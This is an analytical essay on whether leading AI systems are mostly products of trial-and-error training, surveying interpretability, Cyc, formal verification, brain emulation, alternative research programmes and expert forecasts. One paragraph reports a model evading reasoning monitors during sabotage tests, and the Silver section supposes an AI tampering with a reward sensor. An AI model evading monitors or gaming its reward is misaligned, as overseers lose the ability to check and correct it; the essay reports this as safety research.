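People still design the architecture and write the training code, although AI models now help with both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI as automating more and more of its own development. Code written by a trained model is "hand-written" only in the sense that it is conventional software.

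Claude's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, are public documents that set out principles in plain English. These principles resemble the rules of symbolic AI, but no program executes them line by line. Developers use them in choosing training examples and deciding which answers to reward, and the model's behaviour depends on what it learns from that training. A model can therefore break a rule in its constitution, whereas XCON, an expert system for configuring computers, could only do what its rules specified.

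The most useful hand-written parts are outside the network. A *code interpreter* runs programs the model writes, and a *proof checker* tests its formal proofs. *Agent software* passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and selects what stays in the model's limited working memory. Codex, OpenAI's agent software, lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. OpenAI says a faster version of Codex, combined with the new model, completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

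Other software decides which model answers. Fable 5.1 uses trained classifiers to look for dangerous requests, and when one detects a possible cyberattack, the system passes the request to an older model. In one security test on coding tasks, Anthropic found that the older model had answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. A customer can thus be using several trained networks connected by conventional code.

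### Marcus's claim for hybrid AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argues that the industry has quietly accepted this view. His main evidence is that o3 and Grok 4 perform better when they use code interpreters, which manipulate symbols by exact rules. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

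Marcus is right that these are hybrid systems, and that some earlier neural network enthusiasts dismissed the need for anything symbolic. Exact arithmetic is also better done by a calculator than by a network that can call one. If the claim is that a pure language model is not the best way to do everything, the industry's products support it.

The claim doesn't show that symbolic parts supply most of the ability. Grok 4 kept about two thirds of its score without tools, while a code interpreter given only the exam question scores zero. One of Grok 4's tools was web search, which finds information rather than reasoning with symbols. The model also has to decide when a program would help, write it and interpret the output. OpenAI taught o3 to do this through reinforcement learning, so even its skill at using symbolic tools came from trial and error.

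This reply also has limits. A model without tools could not update a customer database, for example, and a proof checker that rejects false proofs over thousands of attempts adds reliability that the network may lack. In such cases the system needs both parts, and dividing the credit between them means little. The trained part has the stronger claim overall because it contributes to a wider range of tasks. Developers can connect the same interpreter to a weak model or a strong one, and most of the difference in results comes from the model.

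### Whether the best models are "mostly" trial and error

Whether developers built these systems mostly by trial and error depends on both the measure and the sense:

| Measure | Narrow sense | Middle sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Usually no in 2025, about half for Grok 4, unclear in 2026 | Yes, nearly all | Yes, nearly all |
| Development effort | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
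| Source of abilities | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

The effort row has the weakest evidence, because companies don't publish how their staff divide their time. Collecting data, building environments and writing training code all count as trial and error on Karnofsky's account, and they surely take up much of the technical work. Sales, legal advice and data-centre construction also take many people, but they aren't ways of making a system capable. If they are left out, the row's answer of "probably" seems fair.

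If trial-and-error training is defined in the narrow sense, it is hard to say how much of a model's ability comes from it, because reward learning builds on prediction training and removing either ruins the result. The broad sense also counts searches over readable programs, but it adds little to the middle sense because those searches play a small part in how companies build these models.

### How far people can read the result

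A network's individual units are also called neurons. For years, the standard view was that most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so examining them one by one explains little. Two findings from late 2026 challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. His estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, since they can mean different things. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

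If this holds for the largest models, networks are less of a black box than Karnofsky's phrase suggests. But knowing what each neuron does would still leave much unexplained about how billions of parameters together produce a decision.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team would instead concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

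Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This is easier, but the reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks when researchers told it to. The company attributes the change partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps, which leaves less reasoning to check.

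## Attempts to build AI in other ways

People have tried to build or control AI by writing its knowledge as rules, by proving that its designs are safe, and by copying a brain. Karnofsky's forecast would be wrong if one of these approaches produced transformative AI within 10 to 20 years without relying on trained models. Other researchers reject today's language models but still want systems that learn, so their success would usually make the forecast true.

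### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge. Staff entered statements in a formal language, for example that cats have four legs, and an inference program combined them to draw new conclusions. Lenat's friend Stephen Wolfram wrote in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised the basic idea.

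A good general rule can replace many facts. Suppose Cyc has a classification of 10,000 groups of living things. Stating separately which groups don't overlap ("no mouse is a moose") could take up to 50 million statements, one for each pair. Cyc can instead use a single rule that two groups are separate unless one is known to contain the other.

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written statements. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes a history by Yuxi Liu, he predicted that enough hand-written knowledge would prime a "knowledge pump". Cyc would then learn by reading and by running its own experiments. Expanding Cyc to about 30 million statements took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, but the breakthrough he predicted never happened.

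Cyc gained about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 per person-year afterwards. If Cyc had begun to teach itself, the second rate should have been many times the first, so these figures suggest that it had not. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a statement, but that is unlikely to hide a large acceleration.

Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to list them along with the chain of reasoning that led to each one. Few trained models can justify an answer so clearly. But Cyc's common-sense knowledge was not enough for this work, and developers first had to add new medical information.

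There are several explanations for why Cyc fell short:

- *Too little money.* Cyc cost an average of $5 million a year. Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending five times Cyc's lifetime budget on training environments in a single year. But more money would have helped only in proportion if each statement still needed about as much human work as the last.
- *Slow inference.* When millions of statements might be relevant at each step, a long chain of reasoning is hard to find. Wolfram recalls that Lenat at first saw this search as the main problem. Cyc's developers added special-purpose reasoning methods to speed it up.
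- *The wrong kind of knowledge.* People know that a cat can lose a leg and still be a cat, and they judge such exceptions without consulting a rule. If much of common sense is judgement of this kind, more statements would not have supplied it.
- *Isolation.* Liu, in *Cyc*, criticises Lenat's company, Cycorp, for secrecy and insularity, and finds no evidence that the system was generally intelligent. Outsiders had little chance to test it or improve it.

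These explanations are compatible, and one failed project isn't enough evidence to distinguish between them. But the cost per statement stayed steady, which is evidence against the idea that Cyc was close to success and only needed a larger budget.

Cyc was not built by trial and error in any of the three senses, because people supplied its contents. Its planned later stage would have involved trial and error, because the system would have learned what works from its own experiments. A language model could now write millions of statements for a new Cyc at little cost, but most of the knowledge would then come from a trained model.

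### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI should come with a safety guarantee that others can check. The guarantee needs three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, such as a limit on how toxic a newly designed molecule may be. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

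A safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a system is safe for 1,000 steps, but the world model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. The system is then guaranteed only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of staying safe in the real world. If the chance of error is at most one in a million per step, the guarantee rises to at least 99.9%.

The proposal leaves open how developers build the AI system itself, so the system could be an ordinary trained network. Trained models could also help with all three parts of the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program, that networks could recognise concepts too vague to define by hand, and that learned theorem provers could find the proofs.

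Guaranteed safe AI is therefore not usually a fully specified design, because its makers state what the system must not do but not how it works. If the system is a trained network, it counts as trial and error in the middle sense, and also in the narrow sense if its abilities come from reward learning. A version with a hand-written controller and world model would fall outside all three senses. Engineers already build such systems for aircraft, but according to the proposal, people may be unable to write an accurate enough model of something like the world economy.

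### Turning networks into provable code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and want the AI systems people end up using to be mostly ordinary code, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. In their plan, AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms, then rewrites them as programs that come with proofs of their own safety. Special hardware would run only programs with such proofs. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of code.

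In Tegmark's example, his group trained a small network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its method as a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network was not trained on.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains how the extraction works. The network reads the digits in order and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. When the researchers plotted about 10,000 of these memory states, they found four tight clusters. Each cluster represents one combination of two yes-or-no facts, whether to write down a one and whether to carry a one. The extraction program replaces each cluster with its two facts, records how each state leads to the next, and searches for a simple formula that gives the same results.

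The extraction method solved 32 of 62 small tasks, most of them simple operations on lists of whole numbers. GPT-4, writing programs from examples, solved 30. It missed 13 that the extraction method solved, so the two together solved 43. But the researchers included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so extraction failed on nearly half the tasks despite starting from networks that could do them.

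Language models are very large, and Anthropic's interpretability team has found it hard to fully explain how they work. Tegmark hopes to make the task smaller by separating a model's algorithms from its facts, which he thinks take up most of its parameters. Nobody has yet turned a leading model into formally verifiable code this way.

If somebody did, the finished system would contain no neural network, but its methods would have come from training. It would still be mostly a product of trial and error in the middle sense, if judged by where its abilities came from. The danger Karnofsky describes would be much smaller, because people could read the program and prove things about it.

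### Safeguarded AI

The largest public attempt to apply these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. The original plan set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning abilities the approach needed.

ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the money went instead to tools that help large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. She adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time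 to make powerful AI pass through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme runs until the end of 2027 and currently focuses on cybersecurity. It invites teams to work in eight-week cycles, building security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, while a separate team tries to break the results. AI is supposed to make these proofs practical, since they would otherwise take too much work.

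ARIA's change of plan is good evidence for the forecast. A well-funded group that wanted something safer than ordinary trained models decided that training its own models was no longer worth the money, because other developers' models would be good enough. The programme may make AI's products much more trustworthy, but it isn't an independent route to transformative AI.

### Whether anyone can specify the physical world

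Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%. The gap between symbols and the physical world is even wider in biology. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

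A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he picks needlessly hard targets, since proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That is a fair reply for known pathogens, but it doesn't help with new ones. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says some of these proofs would need knowledge of biology that he compares to a thousand years of progress. He likes the idea of verified software tools, but thinks developers who built them instead of general AI couldn't compete.

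Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the predictions could be spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can check. They concede that people may be unable to read a highly accurate model of human behaviour. They propose including many ways people might behave in the world model and proving safety for all of them. But the more behaviour the model allows for, the fewer useful actions an AI can prove safe.

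Proving software correct began to require less human labor in 2026. The seL4 developers had produced only about 435 lines of code per person-year for their verified operating-system core. AI models that can settle famous open problems in mathematics can presumably take over much of that work. This is a strong argument against the view that verification would always be too expensive for ordinary software.

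This argument is a weaker reply to Dickson. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. An AI-written proof can show that a firewall is free of a specified kind of hole, but if the world model is wrong about how a drug affects the liver, proving more theorems about that model won't correct it.

### Brain emulation

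*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the processes that cause a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, while an emulation of the writer's brain could remember the event.

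To build an emulation, researchers record living neurons, map the connections between them and combine both kinds of data in a computer model.

*Recording* neural activity is limited even in tiny animals. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in a worm that has only about 300. These recordings last minutes or hours, and often sample too slowly to catch individual signals.

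*Mapping* destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under a microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

In September 2026 researchers published a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report from 新智元, says the map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years and 44 person-years of manual correction. At that rate, correcting a map of the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would take about 23 million person-years. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on automating nearly all of this work, and trained models do more of it each year.

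*Modelling* has produced partial successes. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, describes a 2024 model of the fly's brain. When researchers fed it simulated sugar signals, its activity was reasonably close to that of real flies, and it reproduced a single act of feeding. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain, and the model could not fly or learn. In the same year, a Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, and the team had estimated its connections from a scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

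Within days of the new fly map's release, people were posting videos of virtual flies in computer games. A graduate student put one into Minecraft in two days with help from GPT-6 Astra. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensing to movement. The creator of one demonstration admitted that its fly had trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others.

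### How soon an emulation could arrive

In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human one probably a few decades away. Schons thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that this would cost at least $7 billion and take up to 17 years.

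Mapping a human brain would cost far more. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses a budget of $100 billion, or just over $1 per neuron. At the recent zebrafish price, the map would cost $8.6 trillion. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics processors, a fifth of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, although moving data between them would slow the simulation down.

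Learning may be the hardest brain function to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay whose author worked out many of the estimates with an AI model, notes that scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds. They know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, and a scan that destroys the brain can observe those connections only once. Most current models therefore keep the connections fixed, but an emulation built that way could not form new memories, so it would make a poor scientist. The essay predicts that AGI will arrive before human emulation, partly because emulation gets so little funding.

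Emulation also involves more training than one might expect, because a wiring map doesn't show exactly how strong each connection is or how fast a neuron recovers after firing. Researchers adjust these values until the model's activity matches their recordings, which is trial and error in the middle sense. A perfect scan would leave almost nothing to adjust, so the emulation would fall outside all three senses. If the scan were rough and needed a lot of adjustment, the result would be closer to an ordinary neural network with a layout copied from an animal's brain.

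### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and helped found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion.

LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works, largely from video. Predicting every pixel can't be done, because nobody can foresee how each leaf will move in the wind. So in his design, one network, E, turns a scene, x, into a shorter list of numbers, E(x), that leaves out unpredictable detail. A second network, P, predicts the list for the next scene, y, from E(x) and the action taken, a. Training reduces the squared difference between P(E(x), a) and E(y). The networks could reduce that difference to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, so developers have to add something that prevents this.

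The system uses its model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses those whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In 2025, Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then make robot arms pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that were not in its training data. Doing this with so little robot data is impressive, but these tasks are far simpler than scientific research.

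The system learns from what happens next, so this is trial and error in the middle sense but not the narrow one. People would still write the planning procedure, as they did for AlphaZero's search.

### Silver's learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about $1 billion. Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that AI is running out of useful human data and will have to learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They proposed basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for an AI that gives health advice, rather than on a person's opinion of each answer.

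One of their examples is AlphaProof, which earned a silver-medal score together with AlphaGeometry2. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reward learning. But a proof checker can respond in seconds, whereas a medical treatment may take years to show whether it worked. Silver's approach therefore needs either good simulations or a way to learn from feedback that is scarce and slow.

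If it succeeded, the forecast would come true even in the narrow sense. Karnofsky's worry would also apply directly, because an AI rewarded for a good sleep reading could learn to interfere with the sensor.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also expects language models to fall short, but he thinks their replacement could arrive suddenly. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing, yet the same design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple method of learning that researchers have yet to find.

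Byrnes guesses that this method could train a human-level system with about a thousandth of the computing power that language models needed in 2022. He also guesses that once it did anything impressive that language models can't do, superintelligence would be at most 30 person-years of research away. He compares the method to AlphaZero, which had to improve from random play but then easily passed the best humans.

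Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that a new method would bring a sudden jump. He expects inefficient versions to come first, and developers to combine them with language models. He points out that language models also rest on ideas that would fit into a 30-page guide, yet took years of work to make useful. He estimates that even in Go, far surpassing the best players took about 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching a skilled human level.

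Byrnes replies that adding imitation might make a brain-like system worse, because an imitating system that hears something puzzling learns to repeat it, whereas a person asks what it means. Greenblatt answers that people also learn a great deal from others' behaviour, and that developers would find some way to use the huge supply of human data.

Greenblatt is more convincing about gradual progress, since a first version of almost any technology is inefficient. But he and Byrnes disagree mostly about speed and warning time, which hardly affects the forecast. Byrnes's system would copy how the brain learns without copying what any particular brain has learned. It would acquire its abilities by trying things and adjusting, so it would count as trial-and-error training in the middle sense and, if rewards guided the learning as he expects, in the narrow sense too.

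### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, wants to build an AI that explains the world but has no goals of its own. He calls it Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero, with about $30 million in funding, to develop it. Scientist AI would produce theories that might explain the available data, then use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Developers could also use it to check another AI's plans.

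Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a network could learn to produce each theory about as often as the theory is likely to be true given the data, rather than look for the single best theory. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and under them the chance that a planned experiment causes harm is 0%, 1% and 50% respectively. A system that used only the most likely theory would estimate no risk. Weighting all three by their probabilities gives a risk of 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.3%, which might be high enough to stop the experiment.

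Scientist AI counts as trial and error in the middle sense, because training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its estimates. Some versions also fit the narrow sense, because the network proposes theories and receives a score for each. But the score depends on how well a theory explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand, so pleasing a judge does less to raise it. If Bengio succeeds, Karnofsky's forecast could therefore prove correct while Karnofsky's reason for worrying about it becomes weaker.

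### How the routes compare

The approaches that need the most understanding beforehand have the least money and the fewest general results. Lack of money limits results, and lack of results puts off investors, who prefer methods that already work. The table therefore can't show how far proofs or emulation would get with a language-model company's budget. It also shows a difference that money alone would not remove. Extra computing power improves trained systems directly, but people would still have to write Cyc's rules, decide what counts as harm or find a way to record a living brain.

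| Route | Understanding needed beforehand | Feedback needed | Gains from more computing power | How well people can check it | Results by December 2026 | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language models | How to train networks | Text, examples and scores | Large | Poorly inside, better by testing | Strong general abilities | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Cyc | The knowledge itself | Corrections from staff | Small, mainly faster inference | Well, step by step | Specialised uses, no general intelligence | About $200 million over 40 years |
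| Guaranteed safe AI | What counts as safe and how the world works | Proof checks and data for the world model | Large for finding proofs, small for choosing specifications | Very well, if the world model is right | Verified software, no general system | £59 million for Safeguarded AI |
| Provable code from networks | What the program must do | Training data, then proof checks | Large for training, uncertain for extraction | Very well | 32 of 62 small tasks in 2024 | Small research groups |
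| Brain emulation | Which biological details matter | Recordings of living neurons | Small until better data exist | Poorly inside, by comparison with the animal | Complete fly map, partial fly models | Probably tens of millions of dollars a year |
| LeCun's world models | How to train networks that ignore unpredictable detail | Video and records of actions | Probably large | Poorly inside, though its plans are explicit | Simple robot tasks | About $1 billion |
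| Silver's learning from experience | How to measure success | Scores from the world or a simulation | Large where feedback is fast | Poorly inside, better by results | Superhuman play in Go and chess, strong formal proofs | About $1 billion |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | The cortex's way of learning | Experience and rewards | Unknown, perhaps little needed | Unknown | No working system | No single large programme |
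| Bengio's Scientist AI | How to train honest probability estimates | Data and scores for theories | Probably large | Better if its theories are readable | Early research | About $30 million at launch |

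## What researchers and forecasters answer when asked

Several surveys and forecasting sites have asked how human-level AI will come about, but none has asked about exactly what Karnofsky forecast. Their questions are about AGI or a similar milestone rather than transformative AI, and they mention bigger models, particular network designs or neural networks in general rather than trial and error. The answers still help narrow the odds, at least for trial and error in the middle sense, which includes prediction training.

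### Expert opinion in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a survey they ran between late 2012 and mid-2013, just after a neural network first won the ImageNet competition. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. They got 170 responses from 549 invitations. People who had attended conferences on AGI supplied 72 of these, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked, and these are ten of the results:

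| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) | 42.0% |
| Methods that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large collections of data | 35.5% |
| A method nobody knew of at the time | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Artificial evolution | 29.0% |
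| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |

These percentages aren't probabilities, because the average respondent chose nearly five options. They show that experts didn't see neural networks as the obvious route, although nearly twice as many chose them as chose logic-based systems. In the AGI conference group, 46% chose brain emulation, while none of the most cited authors did.

Nobody can yet check these answers, because no machine can do most human jobs. But cognitive science came first, and it plays little direct part in how companies build today's leading models. The main ingredients of those models are neural networks, hardware and data, which came fourth, fifth and sixth. The third of respondents who expected a lot from an unknown method were right in one way, because the transformer, the network design behind most language models, dates from 2017. The transformer is still a neural network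 trained by gradient descent, so a method can come as a surprise and also be trial and error.

Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to get people thinking before they guessed a date, and they attached little importance to the exact options. Some answers are also hard to believe, since about 30 people chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim" but only two said the chance of such a machine would never reach 10%.

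At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who answered, about half chose either "never" or an option that covered a century or more. The question assumed that people had to understand thinking before they could build a machine that thinks. Gradient descent doesn't require that understanding, so pessimism about neuroscience was a poor guide to progress in AI.

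### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

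Press coverage tended to treat this as a verdict on language models. The Decoder's headline mentions only language models, and Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling them up won't lead to human-level AI. The question was about scaling up current AI approaches in general, so the doubts extended beyond language models but were only about scaling. The question set no deadline, and "unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%.

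The Decoder lists the weaknesses the report identified in current systems, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and no structured memory of past events. A new kind of training or a new network design could fix any of these, so they give no reason to think that people would have to write the system's knowledge by hand.

When AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques would be needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8% of respondents said at least half. If they are right, a system with human-level reasoning might not be *mostly* a product of trial-and-error training, even if it contained a large trained network.

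A percentage of techniques has no obvious unit. AlphaGeometry would count as mostly trained if the unit were computing power, but not clearly so if it were problems solved, because its hand-written engine did so well alone. It is also unclear what the respondents meant by "symbolic". Only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, which suggests that many had something looser in mind than a logic engine. This is compatible with their other answer, which was about what it takes to match people rather than what "reasoning" means.

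The respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55%, about 260 people, chose reasoning, and 79% of those said it was relevant to their own research. People who work on reasoning know the subject well, but some have spent their careers on symbolic methods and may overrate them.

Events since the survey count against the 61.8%. General language models have won olympiad gold and helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics, where symbolic methods should be strongest, so it is hard to see why human-level reasoning elsewhere would need to be half symbolic.

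Fewer people, 31%, answered the questions about embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. Of these, 35% agreed that artificial evolution, trial and error in at least the broad sense, was a promising route to it.

The sample included many academics and relatively few of the people who build the largest models. Those who build the models have biases too. Fortune quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, predicting that AGI is near, and notes that such predictions help justify enormous spending on computers.

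### Forecasts about deep learning and transformers

*Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers. By about October 2024, 267 forecasters had answered Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their median answer was 95% and their mean was 84.8%.

The gap between the median and the mean means that a minority disagreed strongly. For example, if everyone had answered either 95% or 30%, about one forecaster in six would have to have answered 30% to bring the mean down to 84.8%. The median does not reflect this disagreement, so it makes the forecasts look more united than they were.

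Forecasters were much less sure about the transformer. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at about 51% in early 2026. Its rules define a transformer as a network in which different parts of the input exchange information mainly through *attention*, where the network works out how much each token should influence each of the others. A network that mixes attention with other methods qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of this exchange.

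The rules also name recurrent, convolutional and state-space networks as the main alternatives that would not count. Developers train all of these by gradient descent, so if the market resolves to "no", the first AGI will almost certainly still be a product of trial and error. The 49% on that side is therefore hardly evidence against Karnofsky's forecast. Like the forecast, the market is conditional. It cancels all bets if there is no AGI by 2049, so bettors only have to consider what AGI would look like if it arrived by then.

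Karnofsky's forecast would be wrong only if developers stopped relying on training for most of a system's abilities. People use the word "paradigm" for much smaller changes. Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* counts the step from models that predict text to models that reason at length as a paradigm change. At one point, bettors gave a 75% chance that another would follow by the end of 2026. By that standard, paradigms change every couple of years.

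### Why 76% and 95% do not conflict

It may seem odd that 76% of one group doubted current approaches while the typical member of another gave deep learning a 95% chance. The figures measure different things, since 76% is a share of people and 95% is a probability. The two groups also rejected different claims. There are at least four things that someone might deny about the first AGI, and each is a stronger denial than the one before:

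1. It will not come from scaling alone.
2. It will not be a transformer.
3. It will not use deep learning.
4. It will not come from trial-and-error training.

A transformer with a new form of long-term memory would make only the first denial true. A state-space network would make the first two true. The hidden Markov models that once led speech recognition learned by trial and error without a neural network, so an AGI built on something like them would make the first three true. Only something like a successful Cyc or a perfect brain scan would make all four true.

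One person can easily hold all the majority views at once. Here is an invented example:

| How the first AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling current approaches alone | 20% | 20% |
| A transformer with important new ideas | 30% | 50% |
| Another kind of deep learning | 45% | 95% |
| Trial-and-error training without deep learning | 3% | 98% |
| No trial-and-error training | 2% | 100% |

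This person would tell AAAI that scaling alone was unlikely to work, see Manifold's price as about right, and agree with the Metaculus median, while giving trial-and-error training a 98% chance. They might even think that AGI needs several more ideas as important as deep learning, provided that those ideas are about what to train and how.

Deep learning is a form of trial-and-error training, so AGI built without trial-and-error training would also be built without deep learning. If the chance that AGI won't use deep learning is 5%, as the Metaculus median implies, then the chance that it won't come from trial-and-error training is at most 5%. Using the mean instead gives a limit of about 15%.

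These limits do not always hold. A hybrid system could be "based on deep learning" and still get most of its abilities from hand-written parts, in which case Barnett's question would resolve to "yes" and Karnofsky's forecast would be wrong. The ordering also fails if trial and error means only learning from scores, because an AGI that learned entirely by predicting text and video would use deep learning but not trial and error. None of these surveys and markets includes a question about how much of AGI's ability will come from reward learning.

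### RAND on the dispute over scaling

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examine the disagreement behind these numbers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. (They disclose that language models drafted most of the text and people then checked and revised it.) They split the dispute over scaling into whether bigger models will keep improving at the rate seen so far, and whether that kind of improvement leads to general intelligence at all.

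People who answer yes to both rely on *scaling laws*, patterns in which each doubling of an input such as computing power reduces a model's error by about the same fraction. If every doubling cut the error by 5%, ten doublings would cut it by about 40%. These patterns have held while the inputs grew by several orders of magnitude, and people who answer yes see no reason in principle why they would stop. They also take large models' wide range of abilities as a sign that the models are learning something general.

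Sceptics reply that predicting text better is not the same as understanding the world, and that current systems lack a model of how the world works and a grasp of cause and effect. Some add that such systems can't invent the designs that would replace them, so people would have to make the breakthroughs. The supply of good text is also limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the public stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

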